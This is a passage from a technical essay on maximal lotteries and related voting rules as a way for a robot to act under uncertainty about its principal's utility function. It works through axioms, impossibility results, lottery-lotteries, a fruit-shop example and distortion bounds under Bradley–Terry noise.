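A stronger version, often called reinforcement, requires the mixture to permit exactly the lotteries that both priors permit, if there are any. Brandl and colleagues point out that maximal lotteries can fail this version when there are ties. For example, a symmetric cycle over three options and its reverse each have only one maximal lottery, which puts probability 1/3 on every option, but in an equal mixture of the two all margins cancel and every lottery is maximal.

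Neither version restricts the lottery chosen for the mixture when the two priors lead to different lotteries. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) gives an example that mixes a population that has a Condorcet winner with one whose preferences form a cycle. Two similar mixtures can have different maximal lotteries, even though the majority prefers the same option in each pair in both mixtures.

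### Why a deterministic rule cannot have both

In 1978 Young and Levenglick proved that no rule which always picks a single option satisfies both axioms. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) gives a proof that needs only nine voters, and the same idea works for priors. Let a "cycle prior" give probability 1/3 to each of the rankings $x$ over $y$ over $z$, $y$ over $z$ over $x$, and $z$ over $x$ over $y$. A deterministic rule has to pick something here, say $x$. Let an "$x$ prior" give probability 2/3 to $x$ over $z$ over $y$ and 1/3 to $z$ over $x$ over $y$, which makes $x$ the Condorcet winner. Now mix them, with weight 2/3 on the cycle prior and 1/3 on the $x$ prior:

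| Margin | Cycle prior | $x$ prior | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ over $y$ | 1/3 | 1 | 5/9 |
| $z$ over $x$ | 1/3 | −1/3 | 1/9 |
| $z$ over $y$ | −1/3 | 1 | 1/9 |

In the mixture, $z$ beats both other options, so Condorcet consistency requires $z$. But population consistency requires $x$, because the rule picks $x$ under each prior separately. If the rule picks $y$ or $z$ in the cycle, relabelling the options in the $x$ prior produces the same contradiction. This is awkward for deterministic Condorcet rules, because adding rankings that jointly make $x$ the strongest option causes $x$ to lose.

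Lotteries remove the conflict. The only maximal lottery under the cycle prior gives each option 1/3, and the only one under the $x$ prior is $x$ for certain. Because these differ, population consistency doesn't restrict the mixture, and the rule can pick $z$. This is partly a technicality, since there are infinitely many lotteries and two priors seldom lead to exactly the same one, so the axiom applies less often. But combined with a condition about clones, the axiom still excludes nearly every other rule.

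### Clones

Options are clones if every candidate utility function ranks any other option either above all of them or below all of them. Ten apples in a paper bag and ten apples in a plastic bag are clones if no candidate ranks another purchase between them. Independence of clones, which Tideman proposed in 1987, requires that adding clones of one option leave the probabilities of all the other options unchanged.

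Borda's rule violates this axiom. Each candidate gives an option one point for every option it ranks lower, and the option with the highest weighted total wins. If 60% of the prior ranks $x$ over $y$, then $x$ wins. Now add $y'$, a clone that every candidate ranks just below $y$. The score of $x$ is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, while $y$ scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 and wins. Borda's rule satisfies population consistency, so that axiom does not prevent this failure. The failure is serious for a robot that writes its own list of policies, because its choice then depends on how finely it describes them. Mean-max normalisation had the same fault in the earlier example, when a second stall opened.

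Composition consistency is stronger, because it also determines how the clones share their probability. Let $p$ be the lottery that the rule picks when a single option $b$ stands in for the whole set of clones $B$, and let $q$ be the lottery it picks from $B$ alone. The combined lottery must then give

$$\text{probability } p_a \text{ to each } a\notin B,\qquad \text{probability } p_b\,q_c \text{ to each clone } c\in B.$$

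In the cycle from the previous section, the maximal lottery gave $x$, $y$ and $z$ probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. If $z$ comes in three versions that form a symmetric cycle, each version gets 1/6. If one version beats the other two, it gets the whole 0.5. Maximal lotteries satisfy the axiom because clones have identical margins against everything outside their set. The game therefore splits into an outer game, which depends only on the clones' total probability, and an inner game, which depends only on each clone's share of that total.

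No deterministic rule combines population consistency even with the weaker clone axiom, as *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* proves for finite electorates.

The formal definition of clones covers more than options with near-identical descriptions. In the fruit shop, ten apples and a thousand apples are clones, because both rank above everything else under the apple function and both are worthless under the other two. Independence of clones therefore requires that offering a thousand apples as well as ten not change the basket's probability. That is reasonable for paper and plastic bags, but here it assumes that strength of preference doesn't matter.

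### Efficiency

A lottery is *ex post* efficient if it never picks an option $b$ when there is another option $a$ that every candidate prefers to $b$. Maximal lotteries always have this property. Any candidate that prefers $b$ to a third option also prefers $a$ to that option, so $a$ does at least as well as $b$ against every option, and strictly better against $a$ and $b$. If a lottery gave $b$ some probability, moving that probability to $a$ would produce a lottery that beats the original, so the original was not maximal.

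A more demanding condition requires that no other lottery be at least as good for every candidate, and better for one, whatever utilities fit the candidates' rankings. *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, by Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, proves that maximal lotteries based on the sizes of margins satisfy this condition. Variants that transform the margins, including the one that uses only their signs, can violate it. In the paper's counterexample, five equally probable rankings of nine options produce majorities so symmetrical that the signs-only rule gives each option probability 1/9. Moving all the probability from three of the options to three others would benefit all five candidates. This is a better reason to use the sizes of margins than the feeling that ignoring them is wasteful.

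The phrase "whatever utilities fit" matters because the basket meets the more demanding condition too, even though a random draw between the fruits is better for every candidate with the utilities in the fruit example.

### Participation

In an election, participation means that nobody should get a worse result by voting than by staying at home. Garrabrant states it for distributions over utility functions. If one mixes a prior $R$ with extra weight $w$ on candidate $i$, the result should be at least as good by that candidate's own utility function:

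$$U_i\big(f((1-w)R+w\,i)\big)\ \ge\ U_i\big(f(R)\big).$$

For the robot, the extra weight represents evidence. If $u_i$ is Ann's true utility function and the robot becomes more confident of it, Ann shouldn't be worse off as a result.

Moulin proved in 1988 that every deterministic Condorcet rule violates participation when there are at least four options and enough voters, a result known as the no-show paradox. His proof used 25 voters. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) reduced this to 12 with a program that searches for solutions to logical constraints. The program also found a Condorcet rule that satisfies participation with up to 11 voters. The impossibility proofs start from an electorate without a Condorcet winner. Whatever the rule picks there, one can add or remove voters so that participation limits what it can pick next. The proofs continue until the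 Condorcet winner is an option that participation excludes. A robot can't rely on the exception for small electorates, because its probabilities need not be multiples of one eleventh.

For lotteries, whether the paradox disappears depends on how a candidate compares them. *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (2015) gives a general argument that covers maximal lotteries. Let $p$ be maximal for a margin matrix $M$. Let $\phi_i(a,b)$ be 1 if candidate $i$ prefers $a$ to $b$, −1 if it prefers $b$, and 0 if it is indifferent. After adding weight $w$ to this candidate, let $q$ be maximal for $M+w\phi_i$. Then

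$$p^{\mathsf T}Mq\ge 0\quad\text{and}\quad q^{\mathsf T}(M+w\phi_i)\,p\ge 0,\quad\text{so}\quad w\,q^{\mathsf T}\phi_i\,p\ \ge\ p^{\mathsf T}Mq\ \ge 0.$$

So for candidate $i$, the new lottery's outcome is at least as likely to be better than the old lottery's as it is to be worse.

However, the new lottery can have lower expected utility. In the cycle with maximal lottery 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, raise the weight of the ranking "$x$ over $y$ over $z$" from 0.40 to 0.50 and rescale the total to 1. The margins are now in the ratio 6 : 4 : 1, and the maximal lottery gives $x$, $y$ and $z$ probabilities 4/11, 1/11 and 6/11. If the candidate with that ranking has utilities 10, 9 and 0, its expected utility falls from 4.8 to about 4.5, because the lottery moves probability from $y$ to both $x$, which is only slightly better, and $z$, which is much worse. If this candidate is the true one, better evidence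 about Ann has made her worse off in expectation. Maximal lotteries therefore fail participation as Garrabrant defines it. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) cites a proof that the paradox persists for lotteries when participation has to hold for every utility function that fits a voter's ranking.

### The characterisation theorem

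The main theorem of Brandl and colleagues is that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both population consistency and composition consistency. It applies to rules whose input is the share of voters with each strict ranking, and it has four background conditions:

- The set of permitted lotteries is non-empty and convex, so a mixture of two permitted lotteries is also permitted.
- The rule is continuous. If a sequence of priors approaches $R$ and lotteries permitted under them approach $p$, then $p$ is permitted under $R$.
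- With two options and a unanimous preference, the preferred option wins.
- Ties are fragile. Arbitrarily close to any prior with several permitted lotteries, there is a prior with only one.

There must also be an unlimited supply of possible options. A robot meets this condition easily, since its rule should work for any menu.

The proof first shows that, with two options, the rule must follow the majority. Suppose that when a share $r$ of the prior prefers $x$ to $y$, the rule permits only one lottery, which gives $x$ probability $\lambda$. Now suppose there are three options, and share $r$ ranks them $a$, $b$, $c$ while the remaining share ranks them $c$, $b$, $a$. Since $b$ and $c$ are clones, composition consistency gives $a$ probability $\lambda$. But $a$ and $b$ are also clones, so together they get probability $\lambda$, and $a$ gets a fraction $\lambda$ of that, or $\lambda^2$. Hence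 $\lambda=\lambda^2$, so $\lambda$ is 0 or 1. Random dictatorship sets $\lambda=r$, so it fails composition consistency.

The rule must now switch from one option to the other at some share, and population consistency places the switch at one half. Suppose $a$ won with a minority share $r$. It also wins with a share of 1, so population consistency would permit it at every share in between, including $1-r$. But by symmetry only its opponent wins at $1-r$, so $a$ cannot win with a minority share.

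With more options, Brandl and colleagues suppose, for contradiction, that the rule permits a non-maximal lottery under some prior. From that case they construct a region of priors, close to the one that gives every ranking equal probability, where the rule permits an equal draw between several options. They also show that the rule must permit a Condorcet winner under priors in that neighbourhood. In some small ball of priors, the rule therefore permits both the draw and choosing the winner with certainty, which contradicts the fragility of ties. To show that the rule permits every maximal lottery, they approximate any given prior by priors that each have a single maximal lottery, then use continuity.

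Neither axiom is redundant. Of the two axioms, random dictatorship satisfies only population consistency, and the variant that cubes every margin before solving the game satisfies only composition consistency. Another version of the theorem replaces composition consistency with independence of clones and Condorcet consistency. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* extends the results to finite electorates under a weaker continuity condition. That extension requires an unlimited supply of options, because with a fixed universe of five or more options, another rule satisfies the axioms but sometimes permits lotteries that are not maximal.

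### Arrow's conditions

Arrow's theorem, the best-known result in voting theory, leads to maximal lotteries by another route. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one satisfies all three of these conditions. Pareto optimality requires the collective ranking to respect unanimous preferences. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the collective preference between $a$ and $b$ to depend only on individual preferences between $a$ and $b$. Non-dictatorship requires that no single voter always prevail. Majority comparison meets all three conditions, but it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking.

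*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) keeps Pareto optimality and independence and strengthens non-dictatorship to anonymity, which treats all voters alike. It drops transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers $p$ to $q$ and $q$ to $r$ also prefer $p$ to $r$. Individual and collective preferences now range over all lotteries on the options, and they must be continuous, convex and symmetric. Convexity means that if two lotteries are both better than a third, then so is any mixture of them. Continuity and convexity guarantee a best lottery on every menu even when preferences cycle, so one can choose consistently without transitivity.

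Brandl and Brandt then ask which individual preferences allow such a rule. They consider domains that favour no option and allow, among other things, complete indifference and completely opposed preferences. With at least four options, only one kind of preference works. Each voter must prefer lottery $p$ to lottery $q$ exactly when $p$ is more likely to produce the better outcome:

$$\sum_{a,b}p_a\,\phi_i(a,b)\,q_b>0,\qquad \phi_i(a,b)\in\{-1,0,1\}.$$

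With at least five options, the collective preference must then come from adding the voters' functions $\phi_i$ with equal weights. This sum is the margin matrix, up to scale, so the collectively best lotteries are the maximal lotteries.

The result depends mostly on the assumption about individual preferences. Adding voters' ordinary utilities, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, can violate independence. If voter 1 gives $x$, $y$ and $z$ utilities 1, 0 and 0, and voter 2 gives them 1/3, 1 and 0, then $x$ beats $y$ by 4/3 to 1. If voter 1 instead gives $y$ a utility of 1/2, $y$ wins by 3/2 to 4/3, even though both voters still have the same preference between $x$ and $y$. This happens because the size of a preference between two options depends on a scale that other options help to set. Under pairwise comparison every strict preference has size 1, so adding no longer violates independence.

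If all preferences, including collective ones, must follow expected utility, Arrow's conditions with anonymity allow only voters with two levels of utility. With four or more options, the rule is then approval voting, which ranks options by how many voters give them the higher level. In the fruit shop without the basket, every candidate utility function has two levels, 10 for one fruit and 0 for the others. The basket adds a third level, and Ann finds it as good as a one-in-ten chance of ten apples. If she compared lotteries by which is more likely to turn out better, she would find it as good as a one-in-two chance of ten apples. The theorem applies to people who compare lotteries in this second way, and the robot has no reason to think Ann does.

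### New options, near-copies and false reports

Maximal lotteries also fail some conditions that one might want. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) shows that adding a new option can increase the probability of an old one. Suppose two of three voters prefer $a_1$ to $a_2$. If these are the only options, $a_2$ has probability 0. Adding a third option can create a symmetric cycle, which gives each option probability 1/3. Similarly, a robot that thinks Ann probably prefers apples to bananas might buy bananas only because oranges became available, which may be hard to explain to her. Brandl and colleagues describe a weaker condition that the rule does satisfy. If a lottery is maximal on a long menu, it is also maximal on any shorter menu that still contains every option to which it gives positive probability.

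The protection against clones is also fragile. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that adding an approximate clone can change a maximal lottery however close the approximation is. Suppose the robot chooses between $x$ and $y$, and a third option $x'$ is almost a copy of $x$:

| Probability | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 0.300 | $x'$ over $x$ over $y$ |
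| 0.195 | $x$ over $x'$ over $y$ |
| 0.010 | $x$ over $y$ over $x'$ |
| 0.300 | $y$ over $x'$ over $x$ |
| 0.195 | $y$ over $x$ over $x'$ |

Without $x'$, the robot picks $x$ for certain, because 50.5% of the prior is on utility functions that rank $x$ above $y$. When $x'$ is added, $x$ beats $y$ by a margin of 0.01, $y$ beats $x'$ by 0.01, and $x'$ beats $x$ by 0.2. The maximal lottery now gives $y$ a probability of 10/11 and each of the other two 1/22. This happens because 1% of the prior is on utility functions that rank $y$ between $x$ and $x'$. If those functions ranked $x'$ directly after $x$, then $x$ and $x'$ would be exact clones, and $y$ would have probability 0. The change matters little in terms of margins, since $x$ and $y$ are nearly tied, but the robot doesn't know how much Ann would mind getting the wrong one.

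Delemazure (2026) proves in *Independence of Approximate Clones* that some such failure is unavoidable for deterministic rules that follow the majority when there are only two options. Suppose 50 voters rank $a$ over $b$ over $c$, 50 rank $c$ over $b$ over $a$, and one ranks $a$ over $c$ over $b$. Only the last voter puts another option between $a$ and $b$, so they are nearly clones. The Condorcet winner is $a$, but if $a$ drops out, its near clone $b$ loses to $c$ by 51 to 50. Maximal lotteries also choose $a$ in the first case and $c$ in the second, so they fail too. Exact clones may also be rare in practice. Delemazure found none in 1,070 local Scottish elections, even though parties often put up several candidates.

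The last failure is of strategyproofness, the condition that no voter can gain by reporting a false ranking. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker give an example with three voters:

| Voter | True ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | $a$, $d$, $c$, $b$ |
| 2 | $c$, $b$, $a$, $d$ |
| 3 | $b$, $d$, $a$, $c$ |

The maximal lottery gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ probability 1/3 each. If voter 3 swaps $a$ and $c$ and reports $b$, $d$, $c$, $a$, the lottery gives $b$, $c$ and $d$ probability 1/3 each. Voter 3 has exchanged a chance of $a$ for an equal chance of $d$, and prefers $d$ to $a$, so the lottery is better for voter 3 under any utilities that fit the true ranking. Manipulation of this kind is impossible when there is a Condorcet winner. If there is no Condorcet winner, not even a tied one, and every possible ranking occurs at least once, some voter can always gain by misreporting.

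Brandt and colleagues prove that, with four or more options, neither maximal lotteries nor any other Condorcet-consistent rule is strategyproof, even if voters compare lotteries by which is more likely to give the outcome they prefer. Gibbard's 1977 theorem implies that random dictatorship is the only efficient, strategyproof rule that treats voters alike.

### Which axioms matter for one principal

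Population consistency is just as well justified when the electorate is a prior about Ann, because it concerns what the robot should do when it doesn't know which of two priors applies and doesn't depend on fairness. *Ex post* efficiency is equally well justified. If every candidate utility function ranks $a$ above $b$, then Ann prefers $a$ to $b$, provided that her true utility function is among the candidates. Insensitivity to exact duplicates may matter even more for a robot than for a town, since no election official decides what counts as a separate policy.

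None of these three axioms favours maximal lotteries over averaging, because maximising expected utility, given utilities on a common scale, also satisfies population consistency and efficiency and ignores exact duplicates. The characterisation theorem doesn't exclude this rule, because it covers only rules that take rankings as input. The theorem is therefore a strong argument for maximal lotteries if the robot trusts only rankings, but no argument against averaging if it has a common scale.

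Much of the appeal of Condorcet consistency comes from fairness. A town that overrules 51% of its residents has to explain to them why their votes counted for less. With a single principal, the axiom requires the robot to choose whichever option she more probably prefers, however little she would gain if that guess is right and however much she would lose if it is wrong. If one of the two conditions in MacAskill and Ord's doctor example had a probability of 51%, the Condorcet winner would be the drug that cures that condition and kills a patient who has the other.

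The case for independence of irrelevant alternatives weakens in a similar way. Among people, the axiom prevents a voter's opinion of a third option from settling a dispute about two others. But Ann's attitude to a third option can be evidence of how strongly she feels about the other two, particularly if she would accept a gamble involving it, and a robot that obeys the axiom ignores this evidence. Anonymity is easier to replace, because once pairwise comparison is assumed, Brandl and Brandt's remaining axioms allow any fixed positive weights, which the robot can take from its prior.

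Strategyproofness matters only when the prior comes from watching Ann, because she may then get better fruit by shopping as if she had different tastes.

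## What is lost when strength of preference is ignored

In the fruit shop, maximal lotteries select the basket, which has utility 1 whichever fruit Ann likes. Buying ten apples, ten bananas or ten oranges with equal probability has an expected utility of 10/3 under every candidate utility function. Even if Bob bought each of these with probability only 1/10 and wasted Ann's money the other 70% of the time, the expected utility would be 10 × 1/10 = 1 under every candidate, the same as the basket's.

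This objection does not require a common scale for the candidate utility functions. Multiplying the apple function by 100 raises the draw's utility from 10/3 to about 333 and the basket's from 1 to 100, so the draw still ranks higher. The objection therefore applies even to a robot that does not average the candidates because it can't compare their units. Utilities also already reflect attitudes to gambles, so the basket's safety is not a further reason to choose it. If Ann disliked gambling enough to prefer the basket to the draw, the basket's utility would be above 10/3.

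The rule goes wrong because it compares outcomes after the draw and counts only which one is better, ignoring by how much. The basket always gives Ann one piece, while a random fruit gives her ten with probability 1/3 and none with probability 2/3. The basket is therefore better in two cases out of three, and the rule gives its one-piece advantage in each of those cases the same weight as its nine-piece disadvantage in the other.

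### Three leaders and anarchy

Garrabrant describes an election with the same structure. Three voters choose a leader from among themselves. Whoever becomes leader gets utility 1 and the other two get 0. They can also choose anarchy, meaning no leader, which gives everyone a utility of $\varepsilon$, between 0 and 1/3. Anarchy beats each would-be leader by two votes to one, so it is the Condorcet winner and, as Brandl and colleagues show, the only maximal lottery. Yet all three voters would prefer to pick a leader at random, which gives each of them an expected utility of 1/3. The fruit shop example is the case where $\varepsilon$ is 1/10.

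Garrabrant doesn't blame maximal lotteries for this, because voters would submit exactly the same rankings if anarchy gave everyone $1-\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$, and anarchy would then be the right choice. Similarly, Bob can't tell from rankings alone whether the basket holds one of each fruit or nine. Any rule that uses only rankings has to treat the two cases alike, even though the basket is clearly the best purchase when it holds nine of each.

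A rule limited to rankings need not buy the basket, because there is no limit to how many times worse than drawing a fruit that could be, whereas the shortfall from wrongly drawing a fruit is limited. If Bob draws a fruit when the basket holds nine of each, expected utility is 10/3 under every candidate utility function when it could have been 9, which is still more than a third of what was available. If he buys the basket when it holds a single slice of each, utility is close to zero under every candidate.

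For Ann's robot the defence is weaker still. *Maximal lotteries for value learning* gives Bob a prior over complete utility functions, so he knows that the basket is worth 1 and not 9. The rule discards this information, which would settle the matter. The defence works only if the utilities in the prior only represent rankings, for instance because Bob has learned about Ann by watching her choose between things but never between gambles. In that case Bob doesn't really know that Ann's utilities are 10, 1 and 0, or that she would prefer the draw.

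### Putting lotteries on the ballot

Suppose we add a fifth option, "one fruit, drawn at random", which has an expected utility of 10/3 under each candidate utility function. It beats the basket unanimously. It also beats ten apples by 2/3 to 1/3, because the banana and orange functions rank a chance of something above a certainty of nothing, and it beats bananas and oranges by the same margin. The new option is therefore the Condorcet winner, and the basket's probability falls from 1 to 0, which is odd because Bob could always have made that draw himself.

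Garrabrant proposes a condition, lottery independence, that rules this out. When a lottery over the existing options is added to the menu as a new option, each original option's overall probability must stay the same, counting the times when the lottery wins and its draw selects that option. This extends independence of clones, because a lottery resembles a clone whose original is determined only after the election. Maximal lotteries violate the condition, as the fifth option shows.

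Adding one lottery isn't enough to repair the rule. A coin toss between apples and bananas gives two of the candidates an expected 5, so it beats the three-way draw by 2/3 to 1/3, and other lotteries beat the coin toss in turn. Garrabrant's repair is to put every lottery on the ballot and find a maximal lottery over this enlarged menu. The result is a maximal lottery-lottery. A lottery-lottery $\Lambda$ is a probability distribution over lotteries, and it is maximal if, for every rival lottery-lottery $K$,

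$$\sum_i p_i\Big[\Pr\big(U_i(\lambda)>U_i(\kappa)\big)-\Pr\big(U_i(\kappa)>U_i(\lambda)\big)\Big]\ \ge\ 0,$$

where $\lambda$ is a random draw from $\Lambda$ and $\kappa$ an independent draw from $K$. In terms of the game, Bob and Carl each draw a lottery, and the winner is the one whose lottery has the higher expected utility for Ann. Bob then draws his purchase from the lottery he holds. The rule uses each candidate's attitude to gambles, but it never compares the units of two candidates, so rescaling the apple function still has no effect.

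The repaired rule gives up Condorcet consistency and satisfies a weaker condition, the lottery Condorcet criterion. This requires an option to win with certainty if it beats every other lottery in a head-to-head vote. Beating every other single option is no longer enough. Garrabrant argues that the ordinary Condorcet criterion is the wrong requirement when the voters' utilities are known and randomising is allowed, because it forces the choice of anarchy. The weaker criterion does not require the basket to win, because the basket loses to the three-way draw.

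### The fruit shop solved

In *Open Problem in Voting Theory*, Garrabrant asks whether a maximal lottery-lottery always exists and points out that the problem generalises the Colonel Blotto game. In that game, two officers with equal forces divide their troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. In the fruit shop, each candidate utility function is a battlefield, and the troops are the probabilities that a lottery gives to the fruits.

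The three-way draw is not itself a solution, because the coin toss between apples and bananas beats it. Bob has to make his lottery unpredictable. One way is to draw a number $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1/3 and give the three fruits, in random order, the probabilities

$$\tfrac23-2t,\qquad \tfrac13+t,\qquad t.$$

The three probabilities always add up to 1. The first is uniform between 0 and 2/3, the second between 1/3 and 2/3, and the third between 0 and 1/3. Because the order is random, each fruit's probability is uniform between 0 and 2/3.

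To see that Carl can't beat this, suppose his lottery gives probability $q_i$ to fruit $i$ and $s$ to the basket. Its expected utility on candidate $i$ is $10q_i+s$, which equals that of a lottery with probability $x_i=q_i+s/10$ on that candidate's fruit. Carl wins on candidate $i$ when Bob's probability for the fruit is below $x_i$, and this happens with probability at most $\tfrac32x_i$. Averaged over the three candidates, his chance of winning is at most

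$$\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac32\,(x_1+x_2+x_3)=\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac{7}{10}s\right)\le\tfrac12.$$

Ties have probability zero, so Bob wins at least half the time and his lottery-lottery is maximal. If Carl buys the basket for certain, he wins only 15% of contests. Overall, Bob buys apples, bananas and oranges with probability 1/3 each, so each candidate utility function gets an expected utility of 10/3.

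The repair works less well when the basket is more generous:

| Pieces of each fruit in the basket | Maximal lottery | Maximising expected utility | Maximal lottery-lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Basket | Ten of one fruit | Each fruit with probability 1/3 |
| 4 | Basket | Basket | Not the basket for certain |
| 5 or more | Basket | Basket | Basket |

With four pieces of each fruit in the basket, every candidate values the basket at 4 and the three-way draw at 10/3. But a coin toss between apples and bananas is worth 5 to two of the candidates, so it beats the basket by 2/3 to 1/3, and Bob can't choose the basket with certainty. Any chance of buying something else lowers the average over the candidates below 4, and a solution that treats the three fruits alike leaves every candidate worse off than the basket would. This is the reverse of the original fault. Expected utility now determines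 which option each candidate prefers, but a strong preference still counts the same as a weak one.

### Whether a solution exists

If the ballot has finitely many lotteries, the same minimax argument as before shows that a solution exists. The argument fails for the infinite set of all lotteries, because the margin jumps when a tiny change in Bob's lottery turns a narrow loss into a narrow win.

Garrabrant conjectured that a maximal lottery-lottery exists and suggested using a grid until this is proved. For three options, this means listing the lotteries whose probabilities are multiples of $1/n$ and solving the resulting finite game. In one example with three voters, the options' overall probabilities were 0.262, 0.415 and 0.323 for $n=30$, and 0.263, 0.417 and 0.320 for $n=40$. The probabilities over lotteries formed an intricate pattern that Garrabrant suspected was a fractal.

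Readers of *Open Problem in Voting Theory* tried several ways to prove that a maximal lottery-lottery always exists. One reader adapted a learning algorithm but withdrew the proof after finding examples in which a sequence of good lottery-lotteries had a much worse limit. Another weakened the definition until a solution had to exist, but the resulting rule could ignore a unanimous favourite half the time. A third showed that some lottery-lotteries come arbitrarily close to maximal if every rival has a reply that stays good when the rival changes slightly.

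The conjecture is false. An AI found most of the disproof, which comes with a proof in the proof-checking language Lean. The counterexample has three options and four candidate utility functions:

| Probability | Utility of $x$ | Utility of $y$ | Utility of $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.32 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.32 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the argument, Carl can choose from five lotteries. One is $z$ for certain, and another is a coin toss between $x$ and $z$. The other three are slightly altered versions of $z$, of that coin toss, and of a coin toss between $x$ and $y$. With suitable weights on the five, Bob's weighted average margin against them is negative whatever single lottery he holds. So whatever lottery-lottery he uses, at least one of the five beats it. Bob can't avoid this by copying Carl, because the alterations must be small relative to the details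 of Bob's lottery-lottery, and Carl sets their size after seeing it.

The weights also imply that Carl can always win by a margin of at least about 1/3,400. A loss that small might not matter to a robot, but it cannot be brought arbitrarily close to zero. Even nearly maximal lottery-lotteries therefore do not exist in this example, and the proviso in the third attempt must fail here too.

Garrabrant also had to correct an argument that lottery-lotteries must inherit population consistency because they are maximal lotteries on a longer menu. Two priors can produce the same overall probabilities for apples, bananas and oranges through different lottery-lotteries, and a mixture of the priors need not then produce those probabilities. Garrabrant had conjectured that population consistency, lottery independence and the lottery Condorcet criterion together single out the new rule. Without population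 consistency, that characterisation fails as stated, and a rule that sometimes has no answer would need a restricted version of it anyway.

A later pair of posts changes the objective. lorxus, in *Maximal Lottery-Lotteries*, chooses whatever maximises the weighted geometric mean of the candidates' expected utilities,

$$\prod_i U_i(\lambda)^{p_i},$$

which is the Nash bargaining solution from the theory of negotiation. A maximum exists because the expression varies continuously. In the fruit shop it again gives each fruit probability 1/3. But this is a different rule with a similar name, as a note that lorxus added to the post acknowledges. If Ann prefers apples with probability 51% and bananas with probability 49%, Garrabrant's rule always buys apples, while the geometric mean gives apples a probability of 0.51.

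lorxus proves some of the new rule's properties, sketches the proofs of others, and reports that its solutions are not unique. The lack of uniqueness is mostly harmless. The logarithm of the geometric mean is strictly concave in the expected utilities, so all solutions give any one candidate the same expected utility. The choice of zero is a bigger problem. Multiplying a utility function by 100 doesn't affect the geometric mean's recommendation, but adding a constant does. If we add 10 to the apple function in the 51% case, so that apples are worth 20 and bananas 10, the probability of buying apples drops from 0.51 to 0.02, although Ann's preferences under each hypothesis are the same as before.

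### Measuring the loss

Voting theorists measure the cost of ignoring strength of preference by distortion. Let $W(a)=\sum_ip_iu_i(a)$ be the average utility of option $a$, with every utility between 0 and 1, and let $W(f)$ be the average utility that a rule $f$ achieves from the information it receives. The distortion of $f$ is the largest value that the ratio

$$\frac{\max_a W(a)}{W(f)}$$

can take, over all cases the rule might face. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is ever lost, and a distortion of 5 means that the rule may achieve only a fifth of the possible average.

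With exact rankings, maximal lotteries have unbounded distortion. Suppose the shop sells $N$ apples, $N$ bananas or $N$ oranges for the price of the basket, and divide all utilities by $N$ to keep them between 0 and 1. Buying only one kind of fruit gives an average utility of 1/3, and buying the basket gives $1/N$. The rankings are the same for every $N$ above 1, so the rule keeps buying the basket. The ratio of the two averages is $N/3$, which is 3.3 for ten pieces of fruit and 333 for a thousand.

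Bob does better by this measure if he ignores Ann altogether. If he picks uniformly at random from $m$ options, he picks the best one with probability $1/m$, so he gets at least $1/m$ of the best average and his distortion is at most $m$. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, cite earlier proofs that every Condorcet-consistent rule has infinite distortion on exact rankings. They also cite a proof that the distortion of any rule, including a randomised one, must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt m$, even when voters' utilities are normalised.

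Distortion assumes that the candidates' utilities are on a common scale, since it divides one average utility by another. A robot that knew the utilities on such a scale would maximise their average. The measure is useful where a common scale exists but the rule can't observe it, as when many people compare products and nobody records how much they care. If the robot doubts that a common scale exists, infinite distortion is weaker evidence against the rule than the unanimous preference for drawing a fruit.

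### What noisy choices reveal

The unlimited loss depends on the assumption that people always choose the option they prefer. Real choices are noisy, and people make more mistakes when they care less. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person with utility function $u$ chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\eta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The number $\eta$ is the inverse temperature. At $\eta=0$ every choice is a coin toss, and as $\eta$ grows the choices become more reliable. (Gölz and colleagues write $\beta$ for it, while Halpern and colleagues use $\eta$.)

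Suppose Ann likes apples, and her utilities are 1 for ten apples, 0.1 for the basket and 0 for ten bananas. With $\eta=5$, she chooses the apples over the bananas 99.3% of the time, but the basket over the bananas only 62% of the time. These frequencies show that the first preference is strong and the second weak, but an exact ranking would record both as certain.

Maximal lotteries respond to this information if the margins come from noisy choices. A random candidate compares the basket with ten apples, and the basket wins with probability $\tfrac13\sigma(-0.9\eta)+\tfrac23\sigma(0.1\eta)$:

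| Inverse temperature $\eta$ | Basket's chance against ten apples | What the rule buys | Best average ÷ average achieved | Upper bound on the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41.9% | Ten of one fruit | 1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 48.7% | Ten of one fruit | 1 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 58.7% | Basket | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 66.2% | Basket | 3.3 | 25.0 |

When the noise is strong, the two candidates with a weak preference for the basket often choose the apples by mistake, while the third almost never chooses the basket by mistake. The switch comes at an $\eta$ of about 11.

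The last column is the result of Gölz and colleagues. They prove that the distortion of maximal lotteries under Bradley–Terry noise is

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}=\left(\tfrac12+o(1)\right)\eta,$$

where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as $\eta$ grows. The bound doesn't depend on the number of options. For comparison, the Borda rule's distortion is at least about $\eta$ when $\eta$ is large.

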